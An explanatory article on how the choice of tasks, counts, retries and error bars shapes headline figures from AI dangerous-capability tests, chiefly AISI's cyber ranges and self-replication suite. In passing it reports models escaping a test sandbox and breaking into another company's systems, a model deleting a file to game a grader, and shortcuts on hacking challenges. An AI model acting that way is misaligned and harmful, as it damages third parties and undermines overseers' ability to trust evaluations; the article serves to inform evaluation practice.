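# How Task Selection Shapes the Headline Numbers on Dangerous AI Capabilities

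## What a dangerous-capability percentage measures and who reads it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. The usual subjects are hacking, biology and chemistry. Governments and AI companies run these tests on new models, sometimes before public release, and tend to report the result as a single number. That number might be the share of hacking tasks a model completes, or how much better novices do at a biology task with AI help.

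One of the best-known figures comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI reported that the best models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks (hacking problems suited to someone early in a security career) 50% of the time on average, up from under 9% in late 2023.

The 50% figure is now out of date. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the trade publication UC Today put the model's apprentice-level score at more than 85%. The same model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that by December 2026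 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. The 50% figure is still a useful example because anyone can trace it from the test to the press coverage and see what was left out.

### From the test to the newspaper

AISI began testing models in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 when it wrote its first public account of the trends. Until then, it had shared its results mainly with AI companies and other parts of government, according to its companion blog post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now thought the public needed them too. It aimed to show broad trends and give governments, industry and the public a common picture. AISI named no models in its own capability charts, did not rank developers, and warned readers against treating the results as a forecast.

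The UK government published two documents of its own on 18 December 2025. In the press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials offered "hard numbers" in place of speculation. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* contains no success rates. The magazine Computer Weekly reported the cyber figure. A note beside the chart in the PDF edition of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives another version of that figure.

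| Version | Earlier rate | Later rate | What stands beside the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, report summary | just over 10%, early 2024 | 50% | apprentice level, average |
| AISI, report's cyber section | under 9%, late 2023 | 50% | apprentice level, average, best models |
| AISI, note in the PDF chart | none | 50%, third quarter of 2025 | apprentice level, average, top models |
| AISI, blog post | 9%, late 2023 | 50% | apprentice level |
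| UK government, press release | under 9%, 2023 | around 50%, 2025 | apprentice level, controlled tests |
| UK government, factsheet | none | none | purpose and intended uses |
| Computer Weekly | under 10%, two years earlier | around half | apprentice level |

Nobody misreported the number. The two starting points differ because AISI counted from different dates. Every version that gives a percentage also includes the word "apprentice-level", without which the percentage means very little.

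The 50% figure describes the best models of one quarter of 2025, but the press release leaves out the word "best", so a reader could easily suppose that an ordinary AI model completed half of such tasks. Neither government document mentions how AISI calculated its average. The press release also changed a second detail. AISI wrote that a model had completed the kind of task that typically needs more than ten years of human experience. The press release says "up to 10 years", which turns a minimum into a maximum and would include a hacker with two years of experience.

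In the press release, government officials included the most important caveat, that the findings come from controlled tests and are not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". But they put it well below the bullet point with the 50%.

The chart behind the 50% figure could have supported other headlines. It has four lines, one for each of AISI's difficulty levels, and in the PDF edition AISI gave it a much calmer title, "AI models perform cyber tasks as well as technical non-experts." Another headline could have reported the first expert-level success, in the second quarter of 2025.

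### The parts of a test

A task is one problem in a test, with its own criterion for success. A task suite is the set of tasks that evaluators compute a score over, and a run is one attempt by a model at one task. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the total number of runs, tasks, steps or people, depending on what the evaluators counted.

For most results in the Trends Report, AISI gave each model ten runs at each task. Three successes give a task a rate of 0.3, and the model's score is the average of its task rates. AISI also computed an error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the task rates by the square root of the number of tasks. In an invented suite of 25 tasks whose rates have a standard deviation of 0.4, the error is 0.4 / √25 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points either way. The error bar estimates how far the score might move if AISI had drawn a different set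 of tasks of the same kind. It does not show whether that kind of task was the right one to pick, however many times the tests are repeated.

Four sorts of test produce most of the figures in this field.

- A capture-the-flag challenge is a self-contained hacking exercise. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Software can grade it automatically.
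- A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attack takes many linked steps. One of AISI's ranges has 32 of them, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.
- A question-and-answer test consists of written questions. AISI has one for biology and one for chemistry, each with over 280 open-ended questions on matters such as experiment design and laboratory technique.
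- An uplift trial measures people. Some participants work with an AI model, while a control group does the same work without it, usually with ordinary internet search. The difference between the groups is the uplift.

The first three involve only a model and a grader. That limits what anyone can conclude from them.

### Four questions and one number

Readers tend to take a capability figure as a measure of whether the model can do a task at all, how reliably it can do it, whether it helps a person do it, or how likely harm is.

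One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot. AISI cautions that it may underestimate what models can do because it does not give them as much computing power as it could and does not always build custom software around them. A score of zero may therefore show only that the model failed under these conditions.

Measuring reliability takes repeated runs, and a suite average can mislead. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50%, and so does one that solves every task on every second attempt. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who can try again, because retrying helps only with the second model.

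Both readings hold only for the tasks in the suite. Somebody had to write or choose those tasks, because there is no complete list of hacking problems from which AISI could have drawn a random sample. A reader needs further reason to think the tasks are typical before concluding "half of what an apprentice does" from "half of these apprentice-level tasks".

A success rate alone can't show whether a model helps people, because that requires a control group working without the model. A model might score well on questions that any novice could answer with a search engine, in which case it adds little. It might also contain information that novices never manage to get out of it. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Keener participants may simply have asked more questions, but either way the outcome depended on the person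 as well as the model.

Estimating the chance of harm requires knowing who is using the model, which obstacle it removes and which obstacles remain, and a success rate includes none of this information. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether it does depends on the user and what they already have. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges, and the propaganda it writes may have little effect if no audience trusts the person spreading it. The same score can therefore indicate almost no danger if the user is a novice, but a good deal if the user is a state laboratory that lacks one piece of know-how.

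Hacking tests come closest to real conditions, because the whole operation happens on computers. Even so, AISI could not say in April 2026 whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system, because its test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A controlled test can also cause real damage. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI models in an internal cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. No score on that test would have included the damage.

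### The general formula

Most suites mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose that evaluators sort their tasks into levels of difficulty. The score for the whole suite is then

**Score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₖ × pₖ)**

where k is the number of levels, each w is the share of the suite's tasks at one level (the shares add up to 1), and each p is the model's success rate at that level under fixed test conditions. In an invented suite, half the tasks are easy and the model solves them 80% of the time. Another 30% are middling, with a success rate of 40%, and the last 20% are hard, with a success rate of 5%. The score is 40 + 12 + 1 = 53%. Hardly any of it comes from the hard tasks, which are probably the ones that a security official would ask about.

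AISI's 50% is the p for apprentice-level tasks, with all the weight on that level, which makes it easier to interpret than a blended score. It still depends on the choice of tasks, because each level mixes different kinds. AISI's cyber suite covers finding flaws in code, exploiting them and developing malware, and a model may well be better at one of these than another.

A model's success rate depends on the fixed test conditions, which include the tools the model may use, how long it may work and whether the developer's safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) are on. AISI once spent two weeks improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it act in steps. After this work, the same model's success rate on the suite AISI uses for development rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

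Evaluators acting in good faith can set every one of these components differently. A team that wants early warning of expert-level skill will choose hard tasks and get lower scores than a team that worries about amateurs and chooses easier ones. Evaluators can also differ on safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests run with the cyber safeguards disabled, which makes sense for finding out what a model is capable of. AISI therefore noted that its results do not reflect performance in public deployment. A researcher who wanted to know what an ordinary customer could extract from the same model would leave the safeguards on.

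### Who uses the figures

AI companies were among the earliest readers. Besides tracking trends, AISI assesses models against the companies' own risk thresholds, the capability levels at which a developer has said it will take extra precautions. According to the factsheet, AISI's findings help companies make release decisions. A minister told the House of Lords, in a debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, that the findings also go to the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre.

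The UK has no single AI regulator. Ministers want existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, to deal with most AI at the point where people use it. So an official who has to interpret a hacking score may specialise in another field.

Legislators get the material in fragments. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, the minister Lord Leong said that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings were strengthening real-world safeguards (Hansard, 2026). Lord Hunt quoted the Trends Report in a second debate within a month, but the passage he chose, about losing control of AI, contains no number. A House of Lords Library briefing likewise cites AISI's statement that some of the capabilities needed to evade human control are improving. In another exchange, also on Westminster Brief, a minister said that AISI had reported a sharp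 rise in capabilities "with continued growth almost certain". AISI's own blog post on the Trends Report said that the trends were not guaranteed to continue, though the minister may have had other advice from AISI.

When ministers pass the figures on to a wider public, they can leave out the conditions entirely. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis (2026) cited AISI's assessment that the capabilities of the most advanced models were "doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate of 4.7 months, which is the doubling time for the length of the tasks that models could complete in a "narrow cyber suite". The models also had to succeed 80% of the time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units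 of text that a model reads and writes), according to AISI's words quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The letter called all of that "capabilities". The ministers were right about the direction, and two newer models had already exceeded the 4.7-month trend by the time AISI published it. The exact rate also mattered little, because Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to take the same basic security measures that the government already recommended against ordinary attacks.

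## Tasks, attempts and steps: what the percentage is a percentage of

Two evaluators can report very different percentages for the same attempts at the same tasks, because they count different things. AISI published several counts from its April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range, which no model had done before. It completed 22 of the steps on average. It did not finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

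In May AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished both ranges.

| Version | What was counted | Result | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | runs that finished "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| April | steps of "The Last Ones" completed, on average | 22 of 32 | 69% |
| April | ranges finished at least once | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Later | runs that finished "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 | 60% |
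| Later | runs that finished "Cooling Tower" | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Later | ranges finished at least once | 2 of 2 | 100% |

A journalist could accurately have put 30%, 50% or 69% in a headline in April. For the later checkpoint, The Decoder used the last row, and its headline announced the first AI model to "clear all cyberattack simulations" from the British agency. There were two simulations, and the model failed seven of its ten attempts at one of them, as a reader could work out from the article.

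Counting steps gives a model credit for partial progress, which helps evaluators compare weaker models that would otherwise all score zero. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. A reader who saw only "50%" might think it took over the network in half of its attempts.

Counting whole ranges has the opposite problem, because with two ranges the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%, and a single lucky run can move a model from one to the next. More runs make a model's average steadier without raising or lowering it, but they also give the model more chances of a lucky run, which raises its best result. AISI did not give every model the same number of runs. Some older models had 15 runs at "The Last Ones" with a small computing budget and only five with the full one.

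### Trying again

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. The chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

**Chance of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If a model succeeds on 30% of runs, the chance that it fails ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is 97%. The chance that it succeeds all ten times is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The same model on the same range could therefore score 30%, 97% or practically zero, depending on whether the score measures the success rate per run, the chance of at least one success in ten, or the chance of ten successes in ten.

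The 97% estimate is very uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (an exact 95% interval). Across that range, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts runs from about 50% to almost 100%.

The later checkpoint's improvement from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts on "The Last Ones" calls for the same caution. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. These scores alone wouldn't establish that the newer version is better, but it probably is, since it also finished "Cooling Tower".

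Another mistake is to put the average for a whole suite into the formula. Tests of ordinary office and programming work illustrate the problem well because detailed results from repeated attempts are available. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave AI agents 500 software repair tasks, ten times each. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of attempts. The formula would predict at least one success in five attempts on 88% of tasks, but the actual figure was 52.9%. It would predict five successes out of five on only 0.5% of tasks, but the actual figure was 15.5%.

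The formula fails here because it treats every task as equally hard for the agent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that evaluators should calculate the repeated-attempt figure for each task first, then average the results.

The choice of count can even move a model from last place to first. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, reports results for three models on 25 tasks, with eight attempts at each. Grok solved 20 tasks at least once, Gemini 19 and Opus 17. But Opus solved six tasks on all eight attempts, while Grok solved one and Gemini none. Grok's lead over Opus on the first count, three tasks out of 25, is too small to conclude much about Grok.

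The gap between two models can change just as much. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B in 51.7%, a gap of about 15 percentage points. When the researchers counted only tasks that a model solved all 20 times, Opus 5 scored 47.5% and Qwen 10.9%, a gap of almost 37 points, even though Qwen solved 89% of the tasks at least once.

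Milletarì and Kundu found that extra training raised the same Qwen model's success rate per attempt on these tasks in all five areas of business, including from 48% to 62% in banking support. But with 20 attempts at each task, the versions with and without the extra training solved almost the same share at least once. The training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do. If a hacking model improved in this way, an attacker with only one chance would gain a lot, but one with unlimited retries would gain little.

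Outside a test, attempts are rarely independent. Li and colleagues reset every record between attempts so that one could not affect another, but nobody resets a real target. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, who then change passwords or repair the weakness, and that can ruin all later attempts. But an attacker can also learn from a failure or keep whatever access it gained. The real chance of success in ten tries could therefore be well below 97% or somewhat above it, and more test runs with resets cannot show which.

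### Chains of steps

Repeated attempts make success more likely, and long chains make it less likely. If an attack needs n independent steps, each succeeds with probability q and a single failure ends the attack, then

**Chance of finishing = qⁿ**

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 32-step chain 19% of the time (0.95³²). Raising the per-step rate from 96.3% to 98.4% raises the completion rate from 30% to 60%. On this arithmetic, the later Mythos checkpoint could have doubled its completion rate by improving about two percentage points per step, which an evaluator who reported success per step would have described as a slight improvement.

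The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to long tasks in general in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord proposed this as a simple model that seemed to fit the data, but later changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his newer conclusion that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The hazard rate is the risk of failing at each point in a task, and it seems to fall as the task goes on.

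The apparent fall in the risk of failure over time may partly reflect the mix of tasks, according to the same paper. Agents fail hard tasks early, so those still working after several hours disproportionately have easy tasks. The overall risk would then appear to fall even if it stayed constant within each task.

The steps of a real attack also differ in difficulty. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in ten attempts at "The Last Ones", and 96 of those came from the three complete runs. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps each. If the 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model with a 30% completion rate would average only about 12 steps in its unfinished runs. Ten runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is what one would expect if the model got through many easy steps and then hit a hard one.

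AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives a clearer example of such an obstacle. GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from this whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

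A step that the model never reached counts as a failure, although the model might have completed it. For example, the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of "Cooling Tower", so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The assumption that one failure ends the attack is too harsh for most hacking, because a model can usually retry a step until its computing budget runs out. But mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of failed runs on three tests of AI agents, the agent kept repeating earlier errors until the run failed. These figures come from reading through the runs, and the paper cautions that judging whether a step was correct is subjective. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026),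 the same work also found that the effect disappears when a model reasons at length before it answers, so it may matter less for the newest models.

### Which figure suits which attacker

An attacker looking for flaws in a program can often download a copy and try as many times as the budget allows without anyone noticing the failures. The relevant figure for that threat is the share of tasks solved at least once, along with the number of attempts it took. Someone trying to break into one well-guarded company may get only one chance, so the success rate per attempt is a much better measure of that threat.

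A criminal group that sends the same model against thousands of companies also needs the success rate per run, but measured across many different networks. At 30%, the group would break into about 300 of every 1,000 companies and would hardly care which ones. Ten runs on one simulated network can only show how often the model breaks into that network, and a real company's network may have no similar weakness.

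Steps matter most where a partial attack does damage or where a person can take over. An intruder may be able to steal files long before controlling the whole network, and a skilled hacker might get the model past the one step where it is stuck. The average number of steps completed is a poor guide to either case. The share of runs that reached a particular point, such as the first stolen password, would be more useful. AISI's charts provide part of this information by marking such milestones, but its text reports the average.

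### Twelve runs of one test

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range "in every completed run". The range is a simulated company network with stronger defences than "The Last Ones". GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. Constantin reported them as runs, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) called them tests in its headline and throughout the article.

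The model was tested 12 times on the same network. The results show that it can reliably beat that network, but showing that it can cope with a variety of defences would have required tests on different networks. The result is impressive, especially since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but it is not the result reported in the headline.

The word "completed" in AISI's statement also affects the percentage. GPT-6 Astra solved the range 11 times, and an infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, so it succeeded in 100% of completed runs, or 92% of the runs AISI started. Excluding the interrupted run is reasonable because EconoTimes describes the problem as unrelated. It would be much less reasonable if the model had crashed its own test environment.

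The usual error bar for a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. If a model succeeds in 12 of 12 runs, the error bar is zero, as if the model could never fail. Milletarì and Kundu warn against that reading, and the same goes for a model that fails every time.

A better method is to find the lowest true success rate that could plausibly produce 12 successes in a row. An exact 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the lower limit is the p for which p¹² = 0.025, or roughly 74%. The model's true success rate on Zero Energy is therefore very probably above 74%, but it may not be 100%.

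This interval applies only to more runs of the same model on the same range under the same conditions. It doesn't limit the true rate on another network, which could be 90% or 5% depending on the defences.

### Clustered error bars

The same confusion can distort the error bars of a large suite if an evaluator treats every result as independent evidence. Running 20 tasks 20 times each gives 400 results, but the 20 results from one task are mostly evidence about that task. Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster.

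Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted a standard correction from the social sciences. It starts with the naive error, the one for independent results, and adds a term for results that belong together:

**Clustered error = √(naive error² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))**

Here n is the number of results, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers every pair of different results from the same cluster, counted in both orders. If a model always solves some tasks and never solves others, the results within each cluster fall on the same side of the average, so the products are positive and the error grows. If the results within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the naive error is about right.

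The correction can be large. When Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied it to a test that repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled.

Milletarì and Kundu show the effect for repeated runs with a simulation of 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 results as independent gave an error of 2.5 percentage points, while the correct method gave 7.3. Their general formula explains why:

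**Variance of the score = τ²/M + v/(M × N)**

With M tasks and N runs per task, the error is √(τ²/M + v/(MN)), where τ² measures how much the true success rates vary from task to task and v is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

If 20 tasks have true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, as in the simulation, running each task once gives an expected error of about 11 percentage points. Running each task 20 times reduces the error to 6.8 points, and even a million runs of each would only reduce it to 6.5. Running 400 different tasks once each would reduce it to 2.5 points. So an evaluator who treats 20 runs of 20 tasks as 400 independent results is claiming the precision of a suite 20 times larger.

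Repeated runs are still worth having. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points between passes through their 500 tasks, depending on the agent. The variation persisted even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, evaluators have mostly reported scores without error bars.

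AISI handles this better than most. The error bars in its Trends Report depend on the number of tasks, as they should. For its later estimates of how fast cyber skills are growing, AISI randomly resampled the tasks, then the runs within each task, 1,000 times and measured how much the results varied.

Careful methods cannot make up for a shortage of tasks, though. AISI's July comparison of open and closed models used 70 tasks with five attempts at each, but the 40 expert-level results came from only eight tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual error-bar formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points.

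A single range (M = 1) can't show how much success varies between ranges, so AISI treated the range results in its July comparison as weaker evidence than the results from its larger suite.

Tasks can form clusters too. If one team writes ten challenges around the same type of software flaw, a model that learns to exploit that flaw may solve all ten. An evaluator who counts them as ten independent tasks gets an error bar that is too narrow, even after handling the repeated runs correctly.

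## How the mix of easy and hard tasks sets the score

Swapping easy tasks for hard ones can move a score much further than any error bar suggests.

Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. One evaluator builds a suite of mostly easy tasks and another a suite of mostly hard ones. A weaker model, which solves 80%, 40% and 5%, also takes both tests.

| | Suite A: 60% easy, 30% middling, 10% hard | Suite B: 10% easy, 30% middling, 60% hard |
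|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 54 + 15 + 1 = 70% | 9 + 15 + 6 = 30% |
| Weaker model | 48 + 12 + 0.5 = 60.5% | 8 + 12 + 3 = 23% |

The weaker model's score on suite A is twice the stronger model's score on suite B. If two companies each published one of these scores in a model report (an account of a model and its safety tests), most readers would think the weaker model was the more dangerous one.

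Giving both models the same suite solves the problem here because the stronger model is better at every difficulty level, but this doesn't always work. A third model that solves 70% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones would score 60% on suite A, ten points below the stronger model, and 40% on suite B, ten points above it. Which of those two models is more dangerous depends on whether the worry is many simple attacks or a few difficult ones.

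The mix also affects how much progress a reader can see. If the stronger model's success rate on hard tasks triples to 30%, its score rises from 70% to 72% on suite A and from 30% to 42% on suite B.

A model's overall score is a weighted average of its scores at each difficulty level, so changing the mix can only move it between the lowest and highest of those scores. The stronger model must therefore score between 10% and 90% on any mix of these tasks. A model that did equally well at every level would get the same score on any mix.

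### Who decides what is hard

AISI labels its hacking tasks by the skill and experience a person would need to solve them. The last column below gives the number of tasks at each level in the 70-task suite that AISI used in July 2026 to compare open and closed models.

| Level | Experience needed | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | little or none in security | data analyst | 18 |
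| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | opportunistic cyber criminal | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | ransomware developer | 19 |
| Expert | at least 10 years | veteran with deep knowledge of several fields | 8 |

The year ranges come from the glossary of the Trends Report, but in the report's summary, AISI describes apprentice level as less than one year of experience. A journalist explaining the 50% figure could therefore have cited AISI to say that models do half the work of a beginner, or half the work of someone three years into the job.

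Other evaluators instead measure a task's difficulty by how long people take to solve it. One method takes challenges from hacking competitions and records how long the first human team needed to solve each one. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, accept that this worked for the challenges researchers tried it on, but doubt that it works everywhere. Some cryptography challenges require a program to try a huge number of possible keys. A team may quickly work out how to solve the challenge and then wait for the program to finish, which makes the challenge look harder than it is.

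AISI also labels each task with the time a human expert would take, and uses these times to estimate time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete with a stated probability). It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, so the labels are least certain for the tasks that matter most in testing the best models.

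Both methods measure what is hard for people, but AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. The two kinds of label can also conflict. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, with a much smaller computing budget. The newer checkpoint may account for some of the difference. If it doesn't, the expert-level tasks that the model failed were not the ones that take people longest.

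A model can also find an easier route than the task's designer intended. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging exercise in which the model had to output the same content as a file. The model deleted the file, output nothing and got a nearly perfect score. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a milder case, in which the model took unintended shortcuts on two hard hacking challenges. Google's experts read the records of those runs, judged that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved.

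Difficulty labels also go out of date, because a task that is hard for a person with AI help can stop being hard as the AI improves. The research organisation RAND gave people eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 to solve hacking challenges, and even participants with some security background found the harder ones very difficult. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people without any cyber expertise can now solve all of the challenges using AI agents.

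### The mix in published results

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges. Google DeepMind has published enough detail for anyone to redo the calculations.

| Level | Challenges | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman (the simplest) | 2 | 2 | 100% |
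| Easy | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Medium | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| Hard | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 50 | 12 | 24% |

The total is low mainly because more than half of the challenges are medium difficulty. With the proportions of AISI's 70-task suite, the same four success rates would give 26 + 27 + 4 + 0, or about 56% (the terms are rounded). That is more than double the original score, even though the model still fails every hard challenge. Google's difficulty levels don't match AISI's, so this doesn't predict how the model would have done on AISI's tasks.

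Rodriguez and colleagues also reported a success rate of 16%, from 209 successes in 1,270 runs. Because 1,270 runs can't be divided evenly among 50 challenges, some challenges must have had more runs than others, and those count for more in the 16%. Run counts therefore also weight the score, though less visibly than the mix of tasks does.

AISI usually reports each difficulty level separately, which mostly keeps the mix of easy and hard tasks from affecting the score. But readers may then compare results that measure different things. In the Trends Report, the 50% for apprentice-level tasks is an average, while the first expert-level success, which AISI announced beside it, means only that some model had completed at least one expert-level task.

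The best score on apprentice-level tasks rose from 50% to about 85%, and on expert-level tasks it rose from zero to 73% in about a year. Comparing the earlier 50% on apprentice-level tasks with Mythos Preview's 73% on expert-level tasks could suggest that models had improved by 23 percentage points, which is far too small.

Even the levels of a single test can be hard to compare. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview scored roughly 95% on non-expert tasks, 85% on apprentice tasks, 93% on practitioner tasks and 73% on expert tasks. It apparently did better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks, most likely because AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run on the two upper levels and only 2.5 million on the two lower ones. If so, the difference between those two scores reflects the token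 budgets as well as the tasks.

### How the 73% became a first

AISI reported the 73% for expert-level tasks, "which no model could complete before April 2025". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so another model was the first to complete one, about a year earlier.

The cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto left the date out of its headline, *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve Before*. Anyone who read only the headline would think that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve these tasks. The article itself correctly gives the date as April 2025.

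The headline also changed what the percentage measures. AISI averaged success rates over about five runs per task, so the model succeeded in 73% of attempts. It may have solved well over 73% of the tasks at least once.

AISI's sentence is partly to blame. It puts a new model's score beside the year before a first success, which is an odd pairing and easy to misread because two Aprils are involved. Comparing the score with the previous best model's expert-level score would have been more useful. AISI included other models' scores in its chart but not in its text, and reporters write most news stories from the text.

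*Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (McCann, 2026) called the model's apprentice-level result "broadly comparable" to those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, and The Decoder put it in the same top group on the two lower levels. These similar results are weak evidence that the models were equally good, because strong models get similar scores on easy tasks.

The results for long tasks are better evidence. According to AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it also tested that spring, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the 2.5 million token limit. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead, but it was the first to take over AISI's entire simulated company network.

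### Picking tasks from a larger suite

An evaluator can also change the mix by reporting only part of a suite. RepliBench is AISI's test of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. In the summary of the Trends Report, AISI says success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These figures cover 11 of the 20 evaluations in RepliBench, according to a chart caption further down.

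The caption gives no reason for the choice, though there may be a good one. If a model scored 60% on the 11 evaluations, its average over all 20 could be anywhere from 33%, if it failed the other nine completely, to 78%, if it passed them every time. A report of "60% on our self-replication evaluations" could therefore describe a model with any average in that range.

Across the 11 evaluations, the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. A real attempt would need all of these skills in sequence, so a high average that comes from the early stages is less alarming than it looks.

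The choice of tasks can also change estimates of how far open-weight (freely downloadable) models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. It made the estimate by finding a closed model with similar scores and subtracting the release dates. On the 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On AISI's cyber ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

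"4 to 7 months" combines two estimates from two kinds of test and is not a margin of error around one estimate. It also understates how far behind the second open model in the comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was. DeepSeek was five months behind on the short tasks, but more than seven months behind on the cyber range "The Last Ones". It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out.

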